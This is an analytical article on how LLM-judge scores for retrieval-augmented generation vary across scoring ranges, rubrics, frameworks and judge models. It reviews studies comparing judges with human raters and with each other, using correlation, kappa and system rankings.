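| Qwen3.7-Plus | 3.7 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 0.913 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.9 | 0.841 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27.7 | 0.879 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 0.888 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.7 | 0.875 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.5 | 0.696 |

Stronger judges tended to be more stable, but there were exceptions. Llama-3.1-70B was better than Qwen3-8B at separating correct from incorrect responses, yet its scores moved five times as far. The same change of range affects each judge differently, so no single conversion works for all of them.

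The order of systems was much more stable than their scores. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, eight systems kept the same order across six scoring ranges on both MATH-500 and Arena-Hard. On Arena-Hard, their average score was 9.8 points lower with the 0.74–1.48 range than with the 0–5 range. The gaps between systems also changed. GPT-4o-mini led Gemma-3-12B by 2.0 points on the 0–5 range and by 4.4 on a range of −2.35 to 7.85. Most of the systems were further apart than these two, so the stable order is weaker evidence about systems with nearly equal scores. The result also comes from one judge, so it doesn't show that the order would stay the same with a different judge.

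### Reading the grade from the judge

Before a language model writes a grade, it assigns a probability to each grade it could write. The framework can take the most likely grade or average all the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a hard score and the second a soft score.

Suppose a judge using a scale of 1 to 5 gives a 40% probability to 4, 35% to 3 and 25% to 2. The hard score is the most probable grade, 4, which converts to 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 1. The soft score is the weighted average, 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.15, which converts to 0.54. Two teams using the same judge, rubric and answer could report scores 0.21 apart if one used the hard score and the other used the soft score.

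Liu and colleagues tested both methods with small open models on tasks such as summarization, dialogue and translation. In most of the usable runs, soft scores matched the human ranking of responses better than hard scores did. They also tried scales of 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100, and each was the best in at least one of 30 combinations of dataset and judge. Using a validation set to choose the scale and extraction method for each combination worked better on average than always using soft scores on a 1–5 or 1–10 scale.

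These results support using soft scores to rank responses, but scores that rank responses better can still be too high or too low overall. The experiments didn't include RAG. Soft scores can also be computed only if the judge's provider gives access to the probabilities.

A framework can also ask the judge the same question several times. Ragas has a metric for user-defined criteria that takes a majority vote over repeated yes-or-no verdicts. If the user asks for an even number of checks, the code adds one to avoid ties. Suppose a judge accepts a borderline response 60% of the time, and its verdicts are independent. The response passes with probability 0.60 after one check, 0.65 after three and 0.68 after five. For a response that the judge accepts 40% of the time, the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.35 and 0.32. Voting makes verdicts more consistent, but it can change a system's average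 score.

### Detailed rubrics and interchangeable judges

A more detailed rubric might make judges interchangeable. Judges may give different grades because they interpret phrases such as "partly correct" differently. A rubric that specifies how many marks to deduct for a missing fact and how many to give for "I don't know" leaves less to interpret, so any competent judge should give the same grade.

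An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives this argument some support. They tried two additions to the prompt. The first listed every allowed grade. The second told the judge to give fully correct answers the maximum, completely incorrect ones the minimum and partly correct ones something in between. The table shows how often GPT-5-mini's scores on the 6.2–7.2 range differed by more than 10 points from its scores on the 0–5 range.

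| Benchmark | Original prompt | With allowed grades | With meaning of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| AIME | 63.3% | 25.8% | 14.2% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining the grades made the judge's scores nearly consistent across scales on MATH-500, but not on Arena-Hard, where a fully correct answer is harder to define. The experiment used only one judge, so it does not show whether clearer wording would also make different judges agree.

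Judge models given the same prompts can differ widely in how well they agree with human annotators. Han and colleagues gave 54 judges the same two Answer Accuracy prompts, and agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.813 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.005 for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. But the rubric is short, so a more detailed one might have narrowed the range.

Judges could disagree even with a perfect rubric, because a rubric can set the deduction for each error but can't ensure that every judge identifies errors correctly. Suppose a rubric deducts 0.25 for each missing fact, and a response gives the 14-day return limit as "a fortnight". A judge that recognises the two as equivalent deducts nothing, while one that doesn't deducts 0.25. More detailed instructions can also be harder for a weak judge to follow. So a detailed rubric probably reduces the differences between judges without removing them.

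Changing the judge can also change the rubric. According to AWS's documentation, Bedrock's RAG evaluation scores logical coherence on five levels when the judge is Amazon's Nova Micro, but on three when it is Claude Opus 4.5. A response with a small gap in its reasoning could get 0.75 from Nova Micro, but would get either 0.5 or 1 from Opus.

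## Whether the frameworks measure the same thing

Scores from two evaluation frameworks may differ only in scale, like Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, in which case a formula can convert one into the other. The frameworks may instead measure different properties, such as factual correctness and faithfulness, and then no formula can convert the scores. The shoe shop's outdated refund answer, for example, was faithful but wrong. Or the frameworks may be designed to measure the same property but make different mistakes.

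### Answers with known amounts of damage

One way to test a metric is to damage correct answers by known amounts and see whether the score falls. In 2025, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, did this at EURECOM, a research institute in France. They took 100 questions with long answers from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, and made five versions of each answer:

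1. A language model paraphrased the reference answer without changing its facts. This is version A0.
2. Software marked the phrases that carry facts, such as dates and numbers, and skipped any that shared words with the question.
3. A language model ranked the phrases by importance. The software kept the top ones and divided them into four groups, each with a mix of major and minor facts.
4. A language model replaced one group at a time with plausible errors, which produced versions A1 to A4. Each version keeps the earlier errors and adds new ones.

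In an answer about American independence, A1 changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by A4 the answer states that the colonies won their independence from Spain.

Six open-weight models then graded every version directly against the reference answer on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini scored the same versions with RAGAS's factual correctness metric. A third method, similar to TruthScore, used a small natural language inference model to check the claims. The table gives the correlation between the level of damage and the score, so values closer to −1 are better.

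| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grade | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Direct grade | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Direct grade | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| Direct grade | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| Direct grade | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Direct grade | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| RAGAS factual correctness | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
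| Claims with a separate checker | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims with a separate checker | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that methods like RAGAS detect factual errors significantly better than direct grading. But they ran RAGAS with GPT-4o mini and direct grading with six other models, so either the method or the model could explain why RAGAS did better.

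Llama 3.3 70B is the only model used in two of the methods. Its Pearson correlation was −0.74 when it used direct grading (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.70) and −0.83 when it used claims (−0.86 to −0.80). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. That difference of 0.09 is most of the 0.13 gap between RAGAS and the best direct judges, which suggests that RAGAS's lead comes partly from its method and not only from GPT-4o mini.

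The Llama comparison is still confounded because different models judged correctness in the two methods. Llama graded the answers itself in the direct method, but in the claim-based method it only split them into claims, and the smaller, specialised model gave every verdict. Llama did better with this checker than alone, but it might not have done better if it had checked the claims itself. Settling this would require one model to split the answers, check the claims and also grade the same answers directly.

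The way the researchers damaged the answers also gives claim counting an advantage. They replaced facts in four roughly equal steps until about 20% were left, and the average RAGAS score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2. RAGAS was counting almost exactly what they had changed. A judge that grades the whole answer may reasonably treat the first error as the most serious. If it gives the five versions 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, it never scores a worse version above a better one, yet the Pearson correlation between damage and score is only −0.82, compared with −1 for a judge that gives 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

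Some of the damage may not matter to the person asking. For example, one question is who breaks a tie in the US Senate. The first damaged versions cite the wrong article of the Constitution and make the number of tie-breaking votes less precise, but they still say that the vice president breaks the tie. Claim counting lowers the score for each error, while a judge could reasonably give a high grade because the answer is right. Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't know how common such cases are. The two methods may therefore differ partly because they define a correct answer differently.

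### The same judge in different frameworks

An experiment has to keep the judge the same to show what a framework contributes. *RAG Evaluation Tools* (Dilmegani, October 2026) did this for context relevance. Five tools used GPT-4o with their default prompts to score five passages for each of 1,010 questions. One passage was correct, another had the same wording but a wrong answer, and a third covered the topic without answering the question. The other two were even less relevant.

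The table shows how often the correct passage got the highest score, including ties. It also gives NDCG, which measures how well the tool's ranking of the five passages matches the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Tool | Possible scores for a passage | Correct passage first or tied | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| W&B Weave | 0 or 1 | 94.5% | 0.910 |
| TruLens | Four levels | 91.2% | 0.932 |
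| Ragas | Five levels, from two averaged grades | 88.8% | 0.930 |
| UpTrain | Three levels | 83.8% | 0.913 |
| DeepEval | Share of statements that are relevant | 78.1% | 0.923 |

Score levels were not comparable between tools, even though the judge was the same. Correct passages averaged 0.46 in DeepEval and between 0.82 and 0.91 in the other four tools. DeepEval splits a passage into statements and counts the relevant ones, so a passage that answers the question but includes other details scores lower.

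Which tool is best depends on how ties are counted. Weave can score a passage only 0 or 1, and the correct passage tied for first place in about 86% of its sets. Weave ranks first if a tie counts as a success, but if the correct passage must score higher than all the others, Weave succeeds 8.3% of the time and TruLens 25.3%.

All five tools gave passages with a wrong answer a higher average score than passages with no answer. The benchmark's intended ranking is the reverse, but without a reference answer, the tools had no way to identify the wrong facts. A passage that answers the question incorrectly is arguably still relevant to it. The tools' scores therefore seem to reflect some shared concept of relevance, despite their different scales.

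This experiment can't separate the effects of the prompt, the scale and the arithmetic, because each tool has its own version of all three. It is also a single run on artificial passages and doesn't measure factual correctness.

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) changed only how documents were given to the judge, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model that decides whether a document supports a claim. They first gave it each document whole, then in pieces of up to 500 tokens, accepting a claim if any single piece supported it. On a set of news summaries by Llama 2 70B, splitting the documents raised the share of claims marked unsupported from 10.9% to 18.9%. Human annotators had marked 4.8%. A claim that combines facts from the beginning and end of an article can be true even though no single piece supports all of it. A framework that splits long documents can therefore change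 a system's score without changing the judge or the definition of the metric.

### Twenty frameworks on the same answers

Neloy and Islam (2026), in *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, ran 20 frameworks on the same 200 sets of question, context and answer. The sets came from the RAGBench dataset and covered three fields of knowledge. Based on heterogeneity statistics and correlations, they conclude that current frameworks don't all measure the same underlying property.

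The heterogeneity statistics, Cochran's Q and I², come from meta-analysis, where researchers use them to compare separate studies of the same effect. If the frameworks take the place of the studies, the formulas are

Q = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here xᵢ is the average score from framework i, x̄ is the weighted average over all frameworks, and k is the number of frameworks. The weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the sampling variance of xᵢ, so more precise averages count for more. If all the frameworks had the same true average, Q would be about k − 1, or 19. Neloy and Islam report a Q of 10,055.63, which gives an I² of (10,055.63 − 19) / 10,055.63 = 99.81%. They interpret this as the share of variance that comes from true differences between frameworks rather than sampling noise.

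The usual test for Q assumes that the studies are independent, as when each clinical trial has its own patients, but here all the frameworks scored the same answers. If most of them give low scores to the same difficult answers, their averages rise and fall together from one sample to another. The differences between them are then less noisy than the formula assumes, and Q probably understates the evidence for a difference. The p-value isn't exact, but a more suitable method, such as comparing the frameworks answer by answer, would probably still find that the averages differ.

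(Another test called Cochran's Q is designed for yes-or-no verdicts on the same items. But its value can't exceed 200 × 19 = 3,800 here, so it can't be the one that Neloy and Islam report.)

A more serious problem is that Q and I² measure differences in the level of the scores. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings from the same 200 rooms would have very different averages and an I² close to 100%, even though both measure temperature. I² also rises with sample size. If the frameworks' true averages had a standard deviation of 0.1 and each framework's scores for individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.3, I² would be about 69% with 20 answers, 96% with 200 and 99.6% with 2,000, although the differences between the frameworks would be the same. An I² of 99.81% is good evidence that the level doesn't transfer, but no evidence that the frameworks measure different things.

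The correlations are more relevant, because a change of scale doesn't affect them. Two accurate measures of the same thing would correlate almost perfectly, even on different scales. Across the 190 pairs of the twenty frameworks, Pearson correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21. At the median, a linear relation with one framework's scores explains only about 4% of the variance in the other's (0.21²).

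Neloy and Islam sorted the frameworks into three clusters. The average correlation was 0.55 among frameworks based on judge models and 0.63 in a group of mixed methods. It was only 0.01 in the third cluster, which contained BERTScore, GaRAGe, HALT-RAG, QAFactEval and RAGChecker, so those five share little except that they differ from the rest. The clusters stayed the same under four methods of rescaling the scores. That would be guaranteed if the methods were linear and the clusters came from Pearson correlations, which linear rescaling doesn't change. Resampling the answers is a harder test, and the third cluster was less stable under it. Two of its members were grouped together in 46% to 97% of the resamples, depending on the pair.

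The 20 frameworks clearly don't all aim to measure the same property, so low correlations between their scores aren't surprising. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and Gharsallah and colleagues note that metrics of this type often fail to separate fluent falsehoods from true statements. QAFactEval checks a text by generating questions about it and comparing the answers with those in the source. Muhamed argues that metrics that predate judge models can't reliably penalise a plausible answer that the passages don't support. Ru and colleagues compared RAGChecker with metrics from four other frameworks, but considered an exact comparison of the scores inapplicable because the metrics have different purposes.

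Two perfect metrics can be uncorrelated if they measure different things. Suppose a quarter of the answers in a test are both faithful and correct, a quarter are only faithful, a quarter are only correct, and a quarter are neither. A perfect faithfulness metric and a perfect correctness metric would then have a correlation of 0. The median of 0.21 is therefore a strong reason not to substitute one framework for another, but it is not enough to determine how much of the disagreement comes from different aims and how much from errors.

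Neloy and Islam also compared verdicts across the clusters and labelled 92.5% of the answers as contested. Only 6% were unanimously judged faithful. These percentages depend heavily on the voting rule, so 92.5% is a poor estimate of how many answers are really doubtful. If each of the three clusters had one vote and its verdicts were random (50/50), they would disagree on 75% of answers. Disagreement on 92.5% would then suggest that the clusters have different pass marks, with one accepting most answers and another rejecting most. If all 20 frameworks had a vote, even good ones would often disagree. When each accepts 95% of faithful answers, with independent errors, all 20 accept only 36% of them (0.95²⁰).

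### Comparison with human raters

Human grades can help show which property a metric measures. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik with the grades of two human raters. The answers came from one RAG system at the French telecoms company Orange. For each question, the system gave GPT-3.5 five passages. Employees had written 96 questions in French about the company's business documents. For 15 of these questions, the documents didn't contain the answer, so the system was supposed to say that it didn't know.

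The raters used this rubric:

| Grade | Answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but with useful information missing or too much unimportant information |
| 3 | Partly correct with small errors, or "I don't know" when the reference answer has the information |
| 2 | Factually incorrect |
| 1 | Off topic |

The human grade also mixes factual correctness with relevance. A true but off-topic answer gets a 1, while a false answer to the right question gets a 2.

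The two raters' grades correlated at 0.85, which Brabant uses as an estimate of the highest correlation a metric could reach. The real limit is probably higher, because he compared the metrics with the average of the two grades, which is more reliable than a single rater's grade. If the raters' errors are independent, a perfect metric could reach about 0.96.

RAGChecker's metrics correlated very strongly with the human grades, especially its recall. METEOR, an older word-matching metric, also did surprisingly well. Metrics for faithfulness and hallucination correlated only weakly, which Brabant expected because they don't use the reference answer. Opik's moderation metric, which looks for harmful content, did not correlate with the grades.

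With only 96 answers, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79, so small differences between metrics mean little. Brabant says he did not aim to rank the metrics. The questions are confidential, but Orange's *Evaluation of RAG Metrics in an Application Context* provides the raw scores and the code, so other researchers can redo the analysis.

RAGChecker therefore did well in this study but was an outlier in the one by Neloy and Islam. The results are compatible, because an outlier is only a metric that disagrees with the others. If most of the 20 frameworks measured faithfulness and one measured correctness perfectly, that one would look like an outlier.

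The difference most likely comes from the use of a reference answer. RAGChecker's recall falls when a response omits something in the reference answer. Brabant's raters also lowered the grade for missing information, so they measured much the same thing. Neloy and Islam's items had a question, a context and an answer, and their final verdicts were about faithfulness. If the items had no separate reference answer, RAGChecker lacked an input it needs, and if they had one, RAGChecker was measuring a different property from the faithfulness metrics. The two studies may also have used different RAGChecker scores, since it produces several.

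### Why one system isn't enough

RAGChecker's strong result in Brabant's study may also be partly misleading, because all the answers came from one system. Suppose a metric doesn't use the answers at all and scores every easy question 1 and every hard question 0. If raters give System A a 5 on every easy question and a 2 on every hard one, the metric's correlation with their grades is 1. If they give System B a 5 on every question, the metric still gives both systems the same average. The metric is therefore useless for comparing systems, but a study of System A alone would not reveal this.

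Brabant uses this kind of imaginary metric to explain a puzzling result. RAGChecker's claim recall is meant to measure retrieval, but its correlation with the grades of the final answers was close to 0.7. A direct measure, the share of the words in the relevant text that the system retrieved, had a correlation of only 0.35. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone could explain claim recall's high correlation. He suggests that claim recall may also reflect how hard a question is, or how easily a reader can extract the answer from the passages.

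Low correlations are easier to interpret. Brabant argues that a metric with a poor correlation doesn't measure what the raters graded, so a study of one system can rule metrics out even if it can't confirm that they work. With 96 answers, this argument is convincing for a correlation near zero but less so for a moderate one.

Ru and colleagues removed the effect of question difficulty when they tested RAGChecker by comparing different answers to the same question. Two annotators chose the response they preferred in each of 280 pairs, drawn from eight systems, for correctness, completeness and overall quality. A metric that measured only question difficulty would give both responses in a pair the same score, so it would have no correlation with these preferences. Answer relevance from ARES had correlations of only about 0.16 to 0.20, which makes sense because it isn't meant to measure correctness.

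With several systems, researchers can also calculate the correlation between a metric and the human grades for each question, then average the results. Brabant recommends using at least two systems that resemble the ones people want to compare. A metric that can distinguish a very good system from a very bad one may not help people choose between two versions of the same product.

### Disagreement about a single property

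Godbole and Jia gave five evaluators the same task, deciding whether a document supports everything in a claim, so different aims can't explain why the evaluators disagreed. Two were general models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo, and three were MiniCheck models built for this task. The claims came from 11 human-labeled datasets, which Godbole and Jia divided into 14.

GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B were almost equally good on average, with balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often marked different claims as unsupported. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims that both marked by the number that at least one marked. If each evaluator marks 30 claims and 20 are the same, the overlap is 20/40, or 50%. The measured overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9. Developers who use an evaluator's list of errors could therefore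 end up fixing different problems depending on which evaluator they choose.

Judges with similar accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On a set of questions for experts, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% and rejected 67%. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had balanced accuracies of 68.5% and 68.8%. Human annotators found 19.2% of one system's claims unsupported, compared with 6.3% for GPT-4-turbo and 31.4% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

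In one dataset, six systems answer questions from supplied passages, much as in ordinary RAG. The table shows the percentage of each system's claims marked as unsupported by the annotators and by four of the evaluators.

| Answering system | Humans | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 13.9 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.9 | 6.5 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
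| Llama 2 70B | 3.6 | 21.0 | 28.1 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.0 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 | 26.8 | 33.1 | 27.6 | 33.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.4 | 23.4 | 31.9 | 23.9 | 26.2 |

All four evaluators reported too many errors, but the excess varied by system, so subtracting a constant from all the scores couldn't correct it. GPT-4-turbo's scores were 2.6 points too high for GPT-4 and 17.4 points too high for Llama 2 70B. As a result, it scored the two systems almost 18 points apart, while the annotators scored them 3 points apart.

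The order of the systems also changed with the evaluator. The annotators found less than half as many unsupported claims in Llama 2 70B's answers as in Mistral 7B's, but both MiniCheck models in the table ranked Mistral higher. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy on this dataset (78.0%), but GPT-4-turbo's ranking was closer to the human ranking, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87 compared with 0.47 for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B.

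Part of the problem may be that the evaluators relied on matching words. They tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document heavily and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its wording. A system that writes in its own words could therefore get a worse score than one that copies, even if both are equally faithful.

On eight datasets, Godbole and Jia also tested whether the differences between systems were statistically significant. On average, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs of systems wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 20% wrong. In each error, either the evaluator or the human labels showed a significant difference, but not both. Neither evaluator ever put a system significantly ahead when the annotators had found it significantly worse. Large differences between systems may therefore be more consistent across evaluators than small ones. The models date from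 2024, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Godbole and Jia advise anyone who says that one system hallucinates less than another to check the evaluator against human labels on claims from both systems.

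## Correlation, agreement and ranking between judges

If two judges score the same answers with the same metric and framework, any consistent difference between their scores comes from the judges. Studies may report correlation, agreement on individual answers or the ranking of systems, and two judges can match well on one of these and badly on another.

### Perfect correlation at different levels

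Suppose three judges score the same five answers. Judge B always gives 0.3 less than Judge A, and Judge C deducts half as much as Judge A.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

Every pair of judges has a Pearson correlation of 1, and all three rank the answers in the same order. But the system's score is 0.72, 0.42 or 0.86, depending on the judge. The gap between the first and last answers is 0.6 for Judges A and B but 0.3 for Judge C.

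Cohen's kappa does reflect the difference between A and B. If the pass mark is 0.6, A accepts four of the five answers and B accepts two, so they agree on three, or 60%. They would agree on 44% by chance, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.29.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B scored answers 23.0 points higher than human raters on average, and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.5 points higher. The two models' scores correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human ratings. Two judges can therefore share errors, so a match between their scores is weak evidence that either is right.

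A judge can also be lenient on one metric and strict on another. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8-27B to score 2,070 runs of AI agents. Gemini's average was higher than Qwen's on one metric and 0.134 lower on another, so no single correction for Gemini's leniency would work. On the first metric, the two judges still ranked the agent configurations almost identically (rank correlation 0.999).

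Kappa can mislead too, when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a RAGAS-style judge with two human annotators. On one document, the judge and the annotators agreed on 93% of 175 faithfulness verdicts, but kappa was −0.01. Almost all the claims had support, so kappa depended on the few that didn't, and the judge and the annotators rarely agreed on which those were.

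Suppose an annotator rejects 4 of 100 claims and the judge rejects 3 different ones. They agree on 93 claims, but they would be expected to agree on 93.2 by chance, so kappa is −0.04. The faithfulness scores nearly match, at 0.96 from the annotator and 0.97 from the judge, even though the judge found none of the real errors.

### 54 judges on one metric

In October 2025, Han and colleagues at NVIDIA published Judge's Verdict, the largest test of judges on a single RAG correctness metric. They ran 54 judges, 43 open and 11 closed, on Answer Accuracy, the RAGAS metric that averages two grades of the whole answer.

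The 1,994 answers came from six datasets, including Wikipedia questions, technical support and company documents. Four language models wrote the answers with either no documents, retrieved passages or the correct passages. Three trained annotators compared each answer with the reference answer and graded it 0, 0.5 or 1.

Each judge had to pass two tests:

1. Its scores had to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human grades.
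2. Its agreement with the annotators, measured by kappa, had to be close to or above their agreement with each other, which averaged 0.801.

For the second test, Han and colleagues calculated

z = (judge's average kappa with the humans − average kappa between humans) / standard deviation of the kappas between humans

A judge counted as human-like if z was between −1 and 1, and as super-consistent if z was above 1. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first test. Of those 36, 23 were human-like, 4 were super-consistent and 9 failed because z was below −1. The table shows some of the results.

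| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.862 | 0.792 | 0.41 | Human-like |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.831 | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.823 | 0.754 | −1.31 | Failed on agreement |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Failed on agreement |
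| GPT-4o mini | 0.804 | 0.709 | −2.16 | Failed on agreement |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.793 | 0.703 | −2.52 | Failed on correlation |

Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone isn't enough to choose a judge. They illustrate this with an imaginary judge that scores 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. The argument is sound, but none of the 54 real judges was like this. The nine that failed on agreement were also the nine with the lowest correlations among the 36, so a correlation cutoff of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges. The two tests probably gave the same result because the scale has few grades and many answers are plainly right or wrong, which leaves a judge little room to score everything too low. On a scale of 0 to 100, their results might differ more.

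The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. Qwen 2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B failed with 0.754, because the comparison with humans differed between judges. If the limit for z were 1.96 instead of 1, 33 judges would pass.

Super-consistent judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues can't tell whether these judges are more reliable than a single person or miss subtleties that people reasonably disagree about. The first explanation doesn't require the judge to have exceptional ability. If two annotators each get 90% of yes-or-no verdicts right and their errors are independent, they agree with each other 82% of the time, but each agrees with a perfect judge 90% of the time.

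The study doesn't show whether scores for different systems transfer between judges, because it pools the answers of all four models and reports neither an average score for each model nor a ranking. A judge can have a high pooled kappa and still overrate one system relative to another. Suppose systems A and B each answer 350 of 500 questions (70%) correctly. The judge accepts 50 of A's incorrect answers, rejects 50 of B's correct ones, and makes no other errors. Across both systems, its verdicts are right 90% of the time and its kappa is 0.76, but it scores A at 80% and B at 60%.

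Test answers that are easy to judge can also inflate correlations. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (Baturova, Bruches et al., 2026) tested 12 judges on Russian question-answering data. Its incorrect examples paired a question with an answer from another dataset, so most were obviously wrong. Each judge's correctness scores correlated at 0.94 to 1.00 with the average of all the judges. That result is weak evidence of how the judges would handle an answer with one wrong date. The NVIDIA answers were more realistic, but they still came from a range of setups, from models working without documents to models given the correct passages.

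A judge's rank in one study may not hold in another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked judges by kappa on three benchmarks, and some judges' ranks changed substantially from one benchmark to the next.

### Human and GPT-4o verdicts at TREC 2024

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual evaluation organised by the US standards institute NIST. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), NIST's assessors and GPT-4o judged 45 systems' answers to 36 questions, deciding whether the first passage cited for each sentence supported it fully, partially or not at all. This kind of support is a form of faithfulness, not factual correctness.

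The assessors judged 22 questions without seeing GPT-4o's verdict, but for the other 14 they saw it and could change it. The kappas and average scores in the table were calculated from the published counts, with partial support scored as 0.5.

| Human method | Verdicts | Exact agreement | Kappa | Human average | GPT-4o average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6,742 | 56% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
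| Editing GPT-4o's verdicts | 4,165 | 72% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Agreement was much higher when the assessors edited GPT-4o's verdicts. Seeing a verdict may have helped them notice support they would have missed, or it may have led them to accept GPT-4o's mistakes. The two conditions also used different questions, so editing may not explain the whole increase. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors in both conditions, by 11 points and then by 9.

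Rankings matched better than individual verdicts. Kendall's tau between the human and GPT-4o rankings was above 0.79 in both conditions. The 45 systems form 990 pairs, and a tau of 0.79 means that about 100 pairs are in the opposite order in the two rankings.

Some of these reversals were large. When the assessors edited GPT-4o's verdicts, they ranked one system 18th, with a score of 0.646, while GPT-4o ranked it 4th, with 0.842. In the from-scratch condition, the assessors scored two systems from the same team 0.777 and 0.709, while GPT-4o scored them 0.846 and 0.861. Someone using GPT-4o to choose between the two would have picked the one the assessors scored lower.

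The human verdicts weren't always right either. Thakur and colleagues took 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed and had another person judge them afresh. This person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31% of the time in the from-scratch condition, and 52% and 37% in the editing condition. Some assessors had overlooked support in the middle or at the end of a passage. One person's opinion can't settle which side was more accurate, and the sample excluded every case in which GPT-4o and the assessor had made the same mistake. But the results suggest that part of the 44% disagreement came from human error.

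Llama 3.1 405B judged the same disputed cases and agreed much more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60 in the from-scratch condition) than with the assessors (−0.20). Like GPT-4o, it often chose partial support where assessors chose none. Using a second judge model might therefore have confirmed GPT-4o's scores without correcting its leniency.

### Rankings over many questions and over one

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) studied a different score for the same 45 systems. For each question, GPT-4o listed up to 20 nuggets (facts that a good answer should contain) and labelled the essential ones "vital". It then checked which nuggets each answer included. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully covers, much like recall in claim counting.

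For 36 questions, assessors edited a draft list of nuggets and checked the answers themselves. For another 20, they wrote the lists from scratch. Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings of systems was 0.89 with the edited lists and 0.73 with the lists written from scratch. Part of that drop came from the smaller number of questions, because tau also fell to 0.83 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 questions with edited lists.

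Tau was much lower, between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the type of list and score, when they ranked the systems separately on each question and averaged the results. They conclude that the method is good enough to compare systems but not to find out what went wrong in an individual answer.

Averaging explains most of the contrast. Suppose one system is truly 0.10 better than another, and the judge's error in measuring that gap on a single question is random, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The judge then scores the better system higher on about 63% of questions. Over 36 questions, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.30 / √36 = 0.05, and the better system has the higher average about 98% of the time. If the true gap is only 0.02, the better system has the higher average about 66% of the time over the same number of questions.

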